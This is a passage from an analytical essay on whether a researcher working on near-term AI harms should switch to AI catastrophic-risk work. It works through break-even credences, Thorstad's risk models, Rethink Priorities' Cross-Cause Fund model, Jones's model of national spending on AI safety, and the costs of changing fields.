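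Catastrophic-risk work may also hinder near-term work. The philosopher David Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert, in *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, that lobbying governments about existential risk has caused a backlash against all AI regulation, including rules on fraud and deepfake pornography. Pierson answered that other AI risks seem to get plenty of attention, citing the many new academic jobs in AI ethics. Neither had measured the effect. If a year of catastrophic-risk work did 0.1 lives' worth of damage in this way, the break-even credence would be 6.25%.

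### When a higher risk makes the work less valuable

The formula assumes that a year of work removes the same share of the risk whether the risk is 5% or 95%. That may be wrong when the risk is very high. People who think catastrophe is almost certain often believe that many separate things would have to go right to prevent it, so any single project is unlikely to make the difference.

One way to model this is to suppose that work shifts the *log-odds* of catastrophe, the logarithm of the odds, by a fixed amount. In other words, it cuts the odds by the same small fraction *e* at every level of risk. The odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), so they fall by *e* × *p* / (1 − *p*). For a small change, the probability moves by (1 − *p*)² times as much as the odds do. Multiplying the two gives:

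fall in probability = *e* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The value of the work is therefore proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a credence of 50% and 0.09 at either 10% or 90%. Someone whose credence rises from 50% to 90% should value the work 64% less.

If *e* is one in a billion, a year of catastrophic-risk work in the example saves 8*p*(1 − *p*) lives. It beats near-term work at credences between 5.3% and 94.7%, so the choice now flips at two credences. At Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%, the work would save 0.0008 lives a year, the same as at 0.01%. The change makes little difference to the researcher, whose year of work would save 0.72 lives at 10% instead of 0.8.

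A catastrophe could also destroy the benefits of near-term work. If it destroyed all of them, near-term work would be worth only 0.4(1 − *p*). The (1 − *p*) would then cancel from both sides, which would return the break-even credence to 5% and remove the upper limit. But some benefits would come before the catastrophe. For example, someone who keeps their savings this year because a bank blocked a fraud benefits even if disaster strikes in 2040.

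Thorstad has a different argument that higher risk needn't make prevention more valuable. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value *v* and carries the same chance *q* of extinction. If humanity survives this century, it gains *v*, and it may go on to gain *v* from the next century, the one after that and so on, each less likely than the last:

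*v* + *v*(1 − *q*) + *v*(1 − *q*)² + … = *v* / *q*

Now suppose someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *q*, and survival is worth *v* / *q*, so the gain is:

*f* × *q* × *v* / *q* = *f* × *v*

Removing a fixed share of the risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving a 2% risk. A higher risk gives people more to prevent, but it also means that humanity will probably die out soon anyway, so there is less future to save. If the work instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, its value falls as the risk rises. The same small cut is worth a hundred times more when the risk is 0.2% per century than when it is 20%.

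Thorstad argues against the idea that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. His argument limits how much future generations can add to the loss, but it leaves the example's *L* of 8 billion unchanged because that figure counts only people alive now. Suppose a century of human life is worth roughly as much as 8 billion lives. If existential risk is 20% every century, the future is worth about five times that, and the break-even credence is 1%. The loss would be a thousand times as large as in the example only if the risk were no more than about 0.1% per century.

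In this model, a year of work that lowers the century's risk by one billionth in absolute terms saves 8 lives whether the risk is high or low. Near-term work saves 0.4, so no change in the risk estimate could reverse the comparison. If the year of work lowered the risk by only one trillionth, it would save 0.008 lives, and near-term work would always save more. The choice therefore depends on how tractable the risk is, whatever its estimated size.

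### The time of perils

The usual reply to Thorstad is that the risk won't stay constant. Humanity may be living through a "time of perils", in which new technology makes extinction unusually likely for a while before the risk falls to a very low level. If so, a higher estimate of the danger from AI this century needn't mean that later centuries are dangerous too. The future remains long, and prevention becomes more valuable as *p* rises, at least while *p* is fairly low.

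AI fits this description better than some other dangers. McAleese uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between risks that accumulate year after year, such as an asteroid strike, and risks that come with a single step, such as building the first superintelligence. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes the same point against Thorstad and adds that a benign superintelligence might permanently remove the other threats.

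Thorstad agrees that a time of perils could give prevention enormous value, but only if it is short and the later risk is tiny. He works out the value of removing a tenth of a 20% risk this century, measured in centuries of human life:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

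Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Pessimists say it is high because technology has become so powerful, yet future technology will be more powerful still. Some pessimists hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad replies that even a single government uniting the world's largest countries would have at most twenty times more reason to prevent extinction than each country has alone, and the pessimists need a far larger change. He leaves out the argument that AI itself will end the dangerous period, which is the most important one for a choice about AI risk, because he considers it too complicated to discuss in one paper.

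*Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5% or 10% probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, which its author admits is a subjective judgement. Even a 5% chance of the 160-century outcome is worth eight centuries, which is 80 times what the same work is worth if the risk stays at 20% forever. So someone who doubts the time of perils but doesn't rule it out can still get a very large *L*. But nearly all the value then comes from an unlikely scenario, and many people distrust a method in which a small chance of a vast gain determines the decision.

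*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's technical report for Rethink Priorities, extends Thorstad's model to 20 scenarios, which combine four patterns of risk with five ways the value of each year might grow. In one set of calculations, an action removes one ten-thousandth of the extinction risk for five years. If risk and value stay constant, this is worth about 0.0005 years of life for the present world population, or four million years of individual life. If there is a time of perils and value grows with the cube of time, as it might if humanity spread through space, the same action is worth about 55,000 years for the whole population, over a hundred million times as much.

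Most of this range comes from assumptions about growth. Within the time-of-perils scenarios, cubic growth makes the action about six million times more valuable than constant value does. Adding a second, later period of danger lowers the result by only about a fifth. An effect that lasts 50 years is worth about ten times as much as one that lasts five, though Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions reduce risk for longer than that. Disagreement about *p* is small by comparison. At the start of the 2022 tournament, the most worried quarter of AI experts gave estimates about 50 times as high as those of the least worried quarter.

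### Counting only people alive today

People who don't want their choice to depend on the distant future can leave it out of the calculation. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do this, because the longtermist argument would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would never accept that.

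In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify more spending on prevention. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17% chance of one or more of these disasters, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is steady. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion of the world's roughly 9 billion people, so an average American has about a 1% chance of being killed by one in the next decade. That is ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

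The economist Charles Jones calculates how much a society should spend. According to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the best ratio of safety spending to ordinary consumption is:

effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

These correspond to *r*, *p* and *L*. For a rough lower bound, Jones supposes that spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level, which is an effectiveness of 0.01. He takes a risk of 1% and values a life at $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying the three gives 1.8%. In his full model, he assumes that spending is more effective, and the result is 15.8% of GDP at a risk of 1% and 8.3% at 0.5%. In most of his scenarios a country should spend at least 1%, but it should spend nothing if the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

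In Jones's model, halving the risk roughly halves the best level of spending on safety. But he compares safety with ordinary consumption, and a society might also be spending too little on preventing fraud or unsafe products. His argument is a good reason to spend less on restaurants and holidays and more on safety, though the researcher still needs *N* to decide whether to take a year from discrimination audits.

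### Does fast AI progress make other work pointless?

Some people think *N* hardly matters any more. If AI transforms the world within a few years, as the forecasts of November 2026 suggest, any work that isn't about AI catastrophe may soon be useless. They claim not only that AI safety is more important, but that rapid progress has *undercut* the other work, leaving it with almost no value of its own. There are three versions of this argument.

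The optimistic argument is that well-behaved AI will solve today's problems better than people can. For example, it might test every hiring system in the country overnight. AI is especially likely to replace research in this way. But even if AI takes over in five years, five years of fairer hiring are worth having. And although AI can find discrimination, making an employer stop takes laws, regulators and political pressure. Near-term AI harms may also be harder for AI to solve than a disease like malaria, because fraudsters use AI to commit fraud, whereas nobody uses it to spread malaria.

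Hazem estimates how much the prospect of human-level AI reduces the value of donations that save children's lives. If human-level AI arrives and goes well, it would soon have saved those children anyway, so Hazem assumes a donation keeps only 10% of its value. If AI kills everyone, a child saved at two might die at four. If human-level AI doesn't arrive in time to matter, the donation keeps its full value. Weighting these outcomes by their probabilities leaves 74% of the value. That figure uses the inputs Hazem later disowned, and it would be lower if AI arrived sooner. The researcher's break-even credence would fall from 5% to 3.7% if her own work kept 74% of its value, and to 0.5% if it kept only 10%.

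The argument that nothing else matters because AI will probably kill everyone changes the break-even credence only slightly. Even if a catastrophe wiped out everything near-term work had achieved, the work would keep its value whenever the catastrophe didn't happen. At a credence of 10%, it would keep 90% of its expected value. Setting 8*p* equal to 0.4(1 − *p*) gives a break-even credence of 4.8% instead of 5%. Nuclear war could also destroy the results of almost any good work, and few people conclude that everyone should work on preventing it.

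The remaining version of the argument is that AI will change the world so unpredictably that today's plans will soon be obsolete, so it would be better to save resources and wait. Some plans should change for this reason. For example, a study of hiring software that will take ten years to affect policy is a worse bet than an audit that an employer can act on next month. But experts who stop working on a problem move on to other work, and may not be available once conditions are more stable. The argument also applies to catastrophic-risk work, because methods that researchers develop on today's models may not work on very different ones.

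None of the three shows that near-term AI harm work is useless, but the researcher can't defend staying in her field just by showing that her work still does some good. Other work can outweigh hers without undercutting it, as it does in the example at a credence of 10%. Most people who favour AI safety over other causes can accept every reply above and keep their conclusion.

AI progress could change the comparison by making near-term harms larger. As employers, banks and public agencies hand more decisions to AI, a single flaw can affect more people, so an audit that finds it can help more people. Cheaper and more convincing fakes give fraudsters more opportunities. Work on these harms might then become more valuable, provided it keeps up with the technology. If the advances that raised the researcher's credence from 5% to 10% also doubled the value of her audits to 0.8 lives a year, her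 break-even credence would rise to 10%, and she would still be undecided.

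## Using existing prioritization models

Other people have built prioritization models that do this kind of arithmetic. These models take estimates of what each option achieves and judgements about what matters, such as how much a future life counts, and produce a ranking of the options or a suggested split of a budget. Ideally, the researcher could run one with a 5% risk of catastrophe and again with 10%, and see whether the ranking or split changes.

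### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

The simplest model in wide use rates a problem on its scale, its tractability and its neglectedness, which means how little work already goes into it. In the numerical version, the three multiply together:

value of one more person = scale × tractability × neglectedness

Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability here is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in effort would solve, and neglectedness is the proportion by which one more person increases the effort. Multiplying tractability by neglectedness gives the *r* in the break-even formula.

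Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people already work on catastrophic risk and that a 1% increase in their number would remove 0.00001% of the risk. One more person is then worth:

(*p* × 8 billion lives) × 0.00001 × (1 / 10,000) = 8*p*

The credence *p* affects only scale, so doubling it doubles the result. But the news that worried the researcher probably worried other people too. If the field also grew to 20,000 people, neglectedness would halve and cancel out the increase.

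Most people who use the framework give rough scores to whole cause areas, which can mislead. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* points out that a cause can score well on all three measures and still contain projects that range from highly effective to harmful. For example, even if AI catastrophe is a more important problem than algorithmic discrimination, a good discrimination audit might do more good than a poor safety project.

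Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, built a more detailed alternative in 2023. Its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model was a software tool for evaluating projects in different cause areas. The tool was part of a research series on whether maximizing expected value means putting existential risk above everything else. That series also contributed to a larger model, which is now used to allocate funding.

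### How the Cross-Cause Fund model works

In 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and uses a model to guide how it divides them among eight other funds. These cover global health, farmed animals, nuclear weapons, biosecurity and AI safety. Donor Compass, a free online tool, uses the same model to suggest a split based on a donor's own values. The fund's first payout, described in Rethink Priorities' *Cross cause fund our first distribution round*, came to more than $700,000 and followed the model's recommendations.

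The model starts with the effects of each fund. Rethink Priorities runs thousands to millions of simulations per fund to produce a range of possible results. For health funds, it counts years of life saved, years of disability avoided and the number of people whose income doubles for a year. For animal funds, it counts years of suffering avoided, and for catastrophic-risk funds, expected years of life saved.

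Adding these up requires a *worldview*, a bundle of moral and empirical assumptions. Each worldview has a moral weight for every kind of effect and a weight for each of six time periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away. The score for one kind of effect is:

score = moral weight × sum of (effect in each period × weight of that period)

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* goes through some examples with data from March 2026. The first worldview gives weight only to humans, and counts effects more than 500 years away at a tenth of their value. GiveWell's fund saves lives mostly in the first few years, so the calculation for that effect is:

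11,706 × 1 + 910 × 0.95 + 325 × 0.85 + 65 × 0.70 ≈ 12,892

Less disability and higher incomes bring GiveWell's total to about 20,000.

Funds that reduce extinction risk get far higher scores, because the model counts all the generations that extinction would prevent and assumes that humanity is living through a time of perils. For such a fund, the effect in the last period is around 10³² years of life. Even if that effect is counted at a tenth of its value, the score is around 10³¹. The weight on the distant future would have to be about 2 in 10²⁸ to bring the biosecurity fund down to GiveWell's level, so in practice it matters only whether the weight is zero.

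When a reader of the launch announcement asked about this, Rethink Priorities confirmed that any meaningful weight on the distant future can have a large effect. Its main safeguard is to use 14 worldviews. Five of them, which together hold 30% of the total credence, give no weight to anything more than 100 years away. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the current version also has two separate reasons for giving a period less weight: effects may fade with time, or nobody may have any idea whether they will be good or bad.

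These huge numbers limit how much a change in *p* can affect the ranking. If the AI safety fund scores 10³⁰ and GiveWell scores 20,000, doubling or halving the AI score doesn't change which is higher. The two scores should be much closer under a worldview that ignores the distant future, so an update is more likely to change the ranking there.

The model lastly allows for diminishing returns before combining worldviews. It allocates an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million. Each step goes to the best option at that point, and that fund's score then falls. The published examples use steps of $10 million. Under the first worldview, a $10 million budget goes entirely to Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity fund. With $100 million, $60 million goes there and $40 million goes to a nuclear weapons fund.

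The AI safety fund gets nothing in either case, which may surprise people who expect concern for the distant future to favour AI safety. Its score is 1.10 × 10³⁰, about a tenth of the biosecurity fund's. If the researcher's update doubled this score, the biosecurity fund's would still be about five times as high. The AI safety fund's score would have to rise about tenfold before a donor with this worldview gave the first $10 million to AI safety.

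### Ignoring the best outcomes

The first worldview is risk-neutral, which means that it scores each fund by the plain average of its simulated results. Other *risk profiles* give unlikely results more or less weight. One of them, called "Continuous Upside Skeptical", is for people who distrust the most optimistic simulations. It counts every result in full up to the 97.5th percentile. Above that, the weight of a result at percentile *k* is:

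weight = *e*^(−(ln 100 / 1.5) × (*k* − 97.5))

A result at the 98th percentile gets about 22% of full weight, one at the 99th gets 1%, and anything from the 99.9th upwards gets none. Rethink Priorities changed only this part of the first worldview and got very different scores:

| Fund | Risk-neutral | Upside-sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
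| AI safety | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead exposure | 18,689 | 16,994 |

GiveWell now gets all of the first $10 million. Its results don't vary much between simulations, so ignoring the best results barely lowers its estimated value.

The AI safety fund's score becomes negative, and about 25 times as large in magnitude. An invented example shows how this can happen. A grant saves 1,000 lives in each of two simulations out of 100, loses 200 lives in each of eight, and changes nothing in the other 90. The average is a gain of four lives, but without the two best results it is a loss of about 16. The AI fund's risk-neutral score is similarly what remains after large possible losses cancel most of the large possible gains.

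The losses come from simulations in which the work backfires. Including them is reasonable because much AI grantmaking tries to influence policy, where Rethink Priorities observes that one bad intervention can damage the prospects of related ones. But the size of the losses is a guess, and so is the 97.5% threshold at which the sceptical profile begins to ignore good results. Rethink Priorities calls this threshold a judgement call and accepts that another would give different results.

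A higher risk of catastrophe could move these two scores in opposite directions. If it doubled both the possible gains and the possible losses from AI safety work, the risk-neutral score would double to 2.2 × 10³⁰ and the sceptical score would fall to −5.4 × 10³¹. Two donors who raised their risk estimates by the same amount could then reasonably disagree about whether the increase was a reason to fund more AI safety work.

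### Combining worldviews

People who aren't sure which attitude to risk is right can divide their credence between worldviews in the model. The model then uses a rule, called an *aggregation method*, to combine the recommendations of those worldviews into one allocation.

Suppose a donor with $10 million has 80% credence in the upside-sceptical worldview and 20% in the risk-neutral one. The simplest method, credence-weighted aggregation, is to split the budget in proportion to these credences and spend each share according to the corresponding worldview. GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million.

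Another method, called Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness, averages each fund's scores and gives the money to the fund with the highest average. Sentinel Bio's is:

0.2 × (1.12 × 10³¹) + 0.8 × (−5.18 × 10²⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10³⁰

GiveWell's average is about 20,000, which is lower than Sentinel Bio's, so Sentinel Bio gets all $10 million. This happens even though the donor thinks it 80% likely that the right worldview is one that gives Sentinel Bio a negative score. With these scores, GiveWell would get the money only if the donor's credence in the risk-neutral worldview fell below about 4.4%. The AI safety fund's average, by contrast, is negative unless that credence is above 96%.

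Rethink Priorities favours bargaining methods because it doesn't want one extreme view to take over the budget. Nash bargaining, for example, chooses the split that maximizes the product of the worldviews' gains. If one worldview gains nothing, the product is zero, so every worldview tends to get something. Rethink Priorities isn't certain that bargaining methods are best, so it divides its credence between methods as well as between worldviews. The final allocation is a weighted average of the results of six methods, down from nine at the launch.

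When each worldview controls a fixed share of the money, a change in estimated AI risk can redirect only the money held by worldviews that already rate AI safety work near the top. In the largest published example, a $100 million budget, animal welfare gets 40%, biosecurity 27%, nuclear weapons 18% and GiveWell 15%. The AI safety fund gets nothing in any of the seven published allocations.

### Raising the discount from 40% to 90%

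The Cross-Cause Fund's actual recommendations use more worldviews than these examples. At launch, the model also cut the score of every fund outside AI safety by a worldview's probability of a near-term AI catastrophe. The figure used was 40%.

One reader doubted that 46% of the money should go to animal welfare when AI might soon transform the world and make today's charities irrelevant. Marcus Davis, who leads Rethink Priorities, replied that the 40% discount was meant to cover that possibility as well as extinction. He added that raising it to 90% hardly changed the share for animal welfare and didn't give much more to AI. The total for catastrophic risks fell, probably because the discount also applied to biosecurity and nuclear weapons.

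This is surprising at first, because the change leaves the other funds with a sixth of their previous value. Davis explained it as an interaction between diminishing returns, attitudes to risk and the way the model combines worldviews. A cautious donor still won't bet on long shots when the alternatives become less effective. In the published scores, for example, a 90% discount cuts GiveWell's upside-sceptical score from about 20,000 to 2,000, which is still far better than the AI fund's negative score. The discount also can't change whether GiveWell or the animal funds are better, since it applies equally to both.

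Under the risk-neutral worldview, a 90% discount would bring biosecurity down to 1.12 × 10³⁰, just above the AI fund's 1.10 × 10³⁰, so the first $10 million would still go to biosecurity. With a larger budget, some money would go to AI, but only from the share this worldview controls.

This test lowers the value of other work (*N* in the break-even formula) but leaves the value of AI safety work (*p* × *r* × *L*) unchanged. A higher risk should also make successful prevention more valuable, and the model handles that separately, when it divides the total risk of extinction between AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities warns that small changes in this division can shift significant portions of the allocation. Davis's result is therefore good evidence against moving most of this budget into AI safety just because fast AI progress makes other work less valuable, but it is much weaker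 evidence about how a doubled risk estimate should change the allocation.

Davis arrived at the 40% by informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI companies, and combining their answers with his own judgement. He called it an approximation that wasn't based on a rigorous model, and hoped to replace it with a formal survey or a Delphi panel, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's. He thought it was probably more important to distinguish the different ways AI could affect each cause, and when.

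Rethink Priorities has since replaced the single discount with a multiplier for each fund. A multiplier below 1 means AI will probably make the fund's work less effective, and one above 1 means AI will probably make it more effective. The model accounts separately for the chance that extinction cuts the benefits short. The multipliers are a clear improvement because the single discount could only make work look less valuable. If more automated hiring doubled the value of the researcher's audits, a multiplier of 2 could represent that.

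A proper sensitivity analysis would show how far the allocation moves when each input changes. Rethink Priorities promised one when it launched the fund, but in November 2026 its *Frequently asked questions* still asked readers to "check back soon". According to the same page, views about risk, the moral importance of animals and the unpredictability of the distant future matter at least as much as cost-effectiveness. The published examples fit that claim, but the page doesn't give a figure for the effect of doubling AI risk.

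The data also have weaknesses. The model is supposed to use marginal value, but Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities acknowledged, in a reply to a reader of the first distribution announcement, that the best estimates the team had found for one animal charity were averages over past spending. She cut one of them by 70% to allow for diminishing returns, which she called a rough guess. Another reader worried that the team's backgrounds leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risk. Davis disputed this description but agreed that no organisation in the field is unbiased, and said this was why Rethink Priorities publishes its assumptions. It also discloses past grants from Longview Philanthropy, which runs the AI safety and nuclear funds.

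### Jones's model of national spending

Charles Jones's model of national spending on AI safety leaves out animals and competing worldviews, so the effect of a change in AI risk is much easier to see.

A typical person has an income *y*, spends *x* of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c*. After about ten years, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. Survivors enjoy a remaining life worth *V*. Jones looks for the spending that maximizes:

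*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *β* × *V*

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction that people get from consumption, *δ*(*x*) is the risk that remains after spending *x*, and *β* makes future benefits count slightly less than present ones. The best level of spending satisfies what economists call a first-order condition:

*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *β* × *V*

The left side is the satisfaction people lose by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is what they gain from the risk reduction that dollar buys. As long as the right side is larger, the country should spend more.

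In the baseline, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, which takes the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A life is worth $10 million, and future generations count for nothing. Jones then changes one input at a time:

| Change to the baseline | Best annual spending (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
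| No change | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| Money can remove up to 80% of the risk | 20.8 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2 |
| Future people count as much as one more present-day population | 29.5 |

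Although halving the risk nearly halves the best level of spending, doubling it raises spending by less than half. The cheapest reductions in risk come first, and each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. At higher levels of risk, the effect of an update is smaller still. With Jones's other inputs, his equation gives about 33% of GDP at the researcher's old estimate of 5% and about 40% at her new estimate of 10%. Her doubling would raise the budget by about a fifth. (This is only a rough guide, because her estimate covers more than two decades and includes outcomes other than extinction.)

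The effectiveness of spending affects the best budget at least as much as the size of the risk does. If money could remove at most a fifth of the risk instead of half, the best budget would fall further than if the risk halved. But more effective spending doesn't always justify a bigger budget. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, the country should spend less than in the baseline, because it can get most of the benefit for less money.

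According to Jones's approximation, the country should spend nothing when:

*ξ* × *T* × *WTP* < 1

*ξ* is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years until the danger comes, and *WTP* is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, as a share of a year's GDP. In the baseline, their product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, which is above 1, so spending is worthwhile. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and the country should spend nothing. It should also spend nothing if spending were five times less effective, since the product would be 0.6.

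If only the risk changes, the threshold for spending anything on safety is a risk of about 0.33% under the approximation and about 0.24% under the full equation. This threshold is similar to a break-even credence. The researcher's estimate was far above it before her update, so in this model the update affects how much to spend on safety but not whether to spend anything.

Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones also tried ten million random combinations, with the risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the combinations and zero in the other third. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average risk was five times higher, but the average best level of spending was only about two and a half times higher, at 20.7%. The best level was still zero in about one combination in eight.

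Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the model for Stanford's business school, that the right figure is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That conclusion is more secure than any exact percentage. The 15.8% and 8.3% come from a March 2025 draft. Jones's August 2025 slides repeat the 8.3% and the results of the random combinations. The final version, Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), is a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2026). Its abstract keeps the claim that at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios but omits the 15.8% and 8.3%, so those figures are safer to cite as results from the draft.

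A country that accepts Jones's conclusion still has to find effective ways to spend the money. Jones ends his slides by asking which ways of reducing the risk are effective, and suggests slowing down to invest in safety research or concentrating on narrow AI for uses such as medicine. He assumes an answer when he sets the effectiveness of spending in his model.

### The missing option

None of these models includes a score for work on near-term AI harms. The Cross-Cause Fund has no fund for it, and Rethink Priorities' announced additions cover areas such as climate change, protecting democracy and the welfare of digital minds. Jones compares safety with ordinary consumption. Users can apply the scale, tractability and neglectedness framework to any problem, but they must supply the numbers themselves.

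The researcher could express her work in Rethink Priorities' units. In the first published worldview, doubling one person's income for a year is worth 0.3 years of life. If saving a life gains 40 years, her illustrative 0.4 lives are worth 16 years, or about 53 income doublings. She can then ask whether a year of her audits does that much good, which is easier to think about than a fraction of a life.

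This conversion can undervalue work on discrimination. Fairer hiring mostly changes who gets a job, so one applicant's gain is often another's loss, and a model that adds up incomes will find little overall benefit. But many people think discrimination is wrong even when total income stays the same. Rethink Priorities includes moral theories that aren't only about adding up benefits, but describes its versions of them as simplified stand-ins. If the researcher studies discrimination mainly because it is unjust, the model leaves out her main reason for the work.

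She can still use Donor Compass to see how much her update matters given her values. The tool has no simple setting for *p*, but she could give the AI safety fund a multiplier of 2 and compare the new allocation with the original. The multipliers aren't meant for this, and using one this way assumes that doubling the risk doubles the value of the work. If the allocation barely changes, she would learn more by thinking about her attitude to risk or to future generations than by refining her estimate. If it changes a lot, it would be more worthwhile to refine the estimate.

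Even then, the result is about where to send money. A fund may have all the money it can use well but too few people with her skills, or it may have plenty of better-qualified applicants. To choose a job, she needs to know how much good she in particular would do in each field, and what she would lose by moving.

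## Deciding whether to stay, test or switch

At 10%, the researcher is well above her break-even credence of 5%, but the break-even figure ignores what she would lose by changing fields. She would have to retrain and get to know new colleagues, and she might never be as good at the new work as she is at the old. These losses create a *switching band*, the range of credences within which the losses from changing fields make it best to stay.

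### Working out the band

Suppose that a move costs one year's output and 20% of productivity in every later year (illustrative numbers, like the payoffs). If the researcher has ten years of work left and stays in her field, she saves 0.4 × 10 = 4 lives. If she moves, she works for nine years at 80% of the usual 8*p*:

0.8 × 8*p* × 9 = 57.6*p*

This is more than 4 only if *p* is above 6.9%. A colleague who already works on catastrophic risk faces the same losses if he switches the other way. He saves 8*p* × 10 = 80*p* lives by staying and 0.8 × 0.4 × 9 = 2.88 by leaving, so he should leave only if *p* is below 3.6%.

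If they estimate the risk at between 3.6% and 6.9%, both of them should stay in their current fields. Two people who agree that the risk is 5% can therefore be right to do different work, just because they started in different fields. Someone whose estimate varies between 4% and 6% with the news never needs to switch.

| Years of work left | Move into catastrophic-risk work above | Leave catastrophic-risk work below |
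|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 3.6% |
| 20 | 6.6% | 3.8% |

The band is wider when less time is left, because the researcher has fewer years to make up for the lost year. At 10%, she gains 1.76 lives by moving if she has ten years left, but only 0.08 if she has three. With two years left, she should stay.

People often give short timelines as a reason to switch quickly, which is right only if a year of work achieves more when powerful AI is close. If a year of catastrophic-risk work removed twice as much risk during the last three years before powerful AI, the three-year threshold would fall from 9.4% to 4.7%. Someone who accepts the forecasts of November 2026 still has to ask whether work done in the next few years achieves more, and whether they could become useful in time.

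The years left to do useful work don't necessarily end when powerful AI arrives. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd says the period that matters is the one in which a person can do the most good, which may include the years just after it arrives. He suggests planning over at least five or ten years.

The size of the loss matters as much as the horizon. If a move took the researcher only the 100 hours that 80,000 Hours says is often enough, and did no lasting damage to her productivity, the ten-year threshold would be 5.03% and the band would almost disappear. If the move took a year and then halved her productivity for good, the threshold would be 11.1%, and she should stay even at 10%.

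### What scientists lose by changing fields

Ryan Hill and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the further scientists move from their earlier work, the less impact their new work tends to have, a pattern they called the "pivot penalty". The study covered 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*.

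Hill's team measured a pivot by comparing the journals a paper cites with those its author had cited before. A paper that cites the same journals in the same proportions scores 0, and one that cites only new journals scores 1. The team counted a paper as high-impact if it was among the most-cited 5% in its field and year. This was true of 7.4% of the papers with the smallest pivots and 2.2% of those with the largest.

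People who change fields may differ from people who stay. Some leave because their work is going badly. Hill's team therefore also compared papers by the same researcher, and still found a penalty, though a smaller one. The COVID-19 pandemic was another check because it drew scientists into a new subject for reasons that had little to do with how their own work was going. Papers on COVID-19 were cited unusually often, but those by researchers who had moved furthest still tended to have less impact than the others.

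A fall from 7.4% to 2.2% is a drop of 70%. If the researcher's useful output fell that far, she would need a credence of nearly 19% for a move to make sense. This is probably too pessimistic for her, because the 2.2% figure applies to people who leave almost everything they used to read, whereas AI ethics and AI safety overlap.

Citations are also a poor measure of the good that research does. An audit that persuades one large employer to withdraw its hiring software might collect three citations, while a widely cited safety paper might mainly help companies sell AI. Citation counts may be especially unfair to people who change fields, because academics in the new field don't know them yet and may take longer to notice their work.

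Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, summarise a review of an earlier version of the study for The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research. The reviewer praised the data and the breadth of the finding, but thought the study should have explored the benefits of pivoting more. They also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals want to publish might explain part of the result, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields. This last point matters for the researcher because, if she used her auditing methods to test models for dangerous behaviour, she might cite many new journals while doing fairly similar work.

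Other studies are more favourable to moving. *Become a better you* (2021) compares scientists' later papers with their own earlier ones, and finds that those who changed direction most tended to gain the most impact. Hill's team instead compared papers far from a scientist's previous work with papers close to it, so both results can be true. Scientists whose early work had little impact have more room to improve and more reason to change direction.

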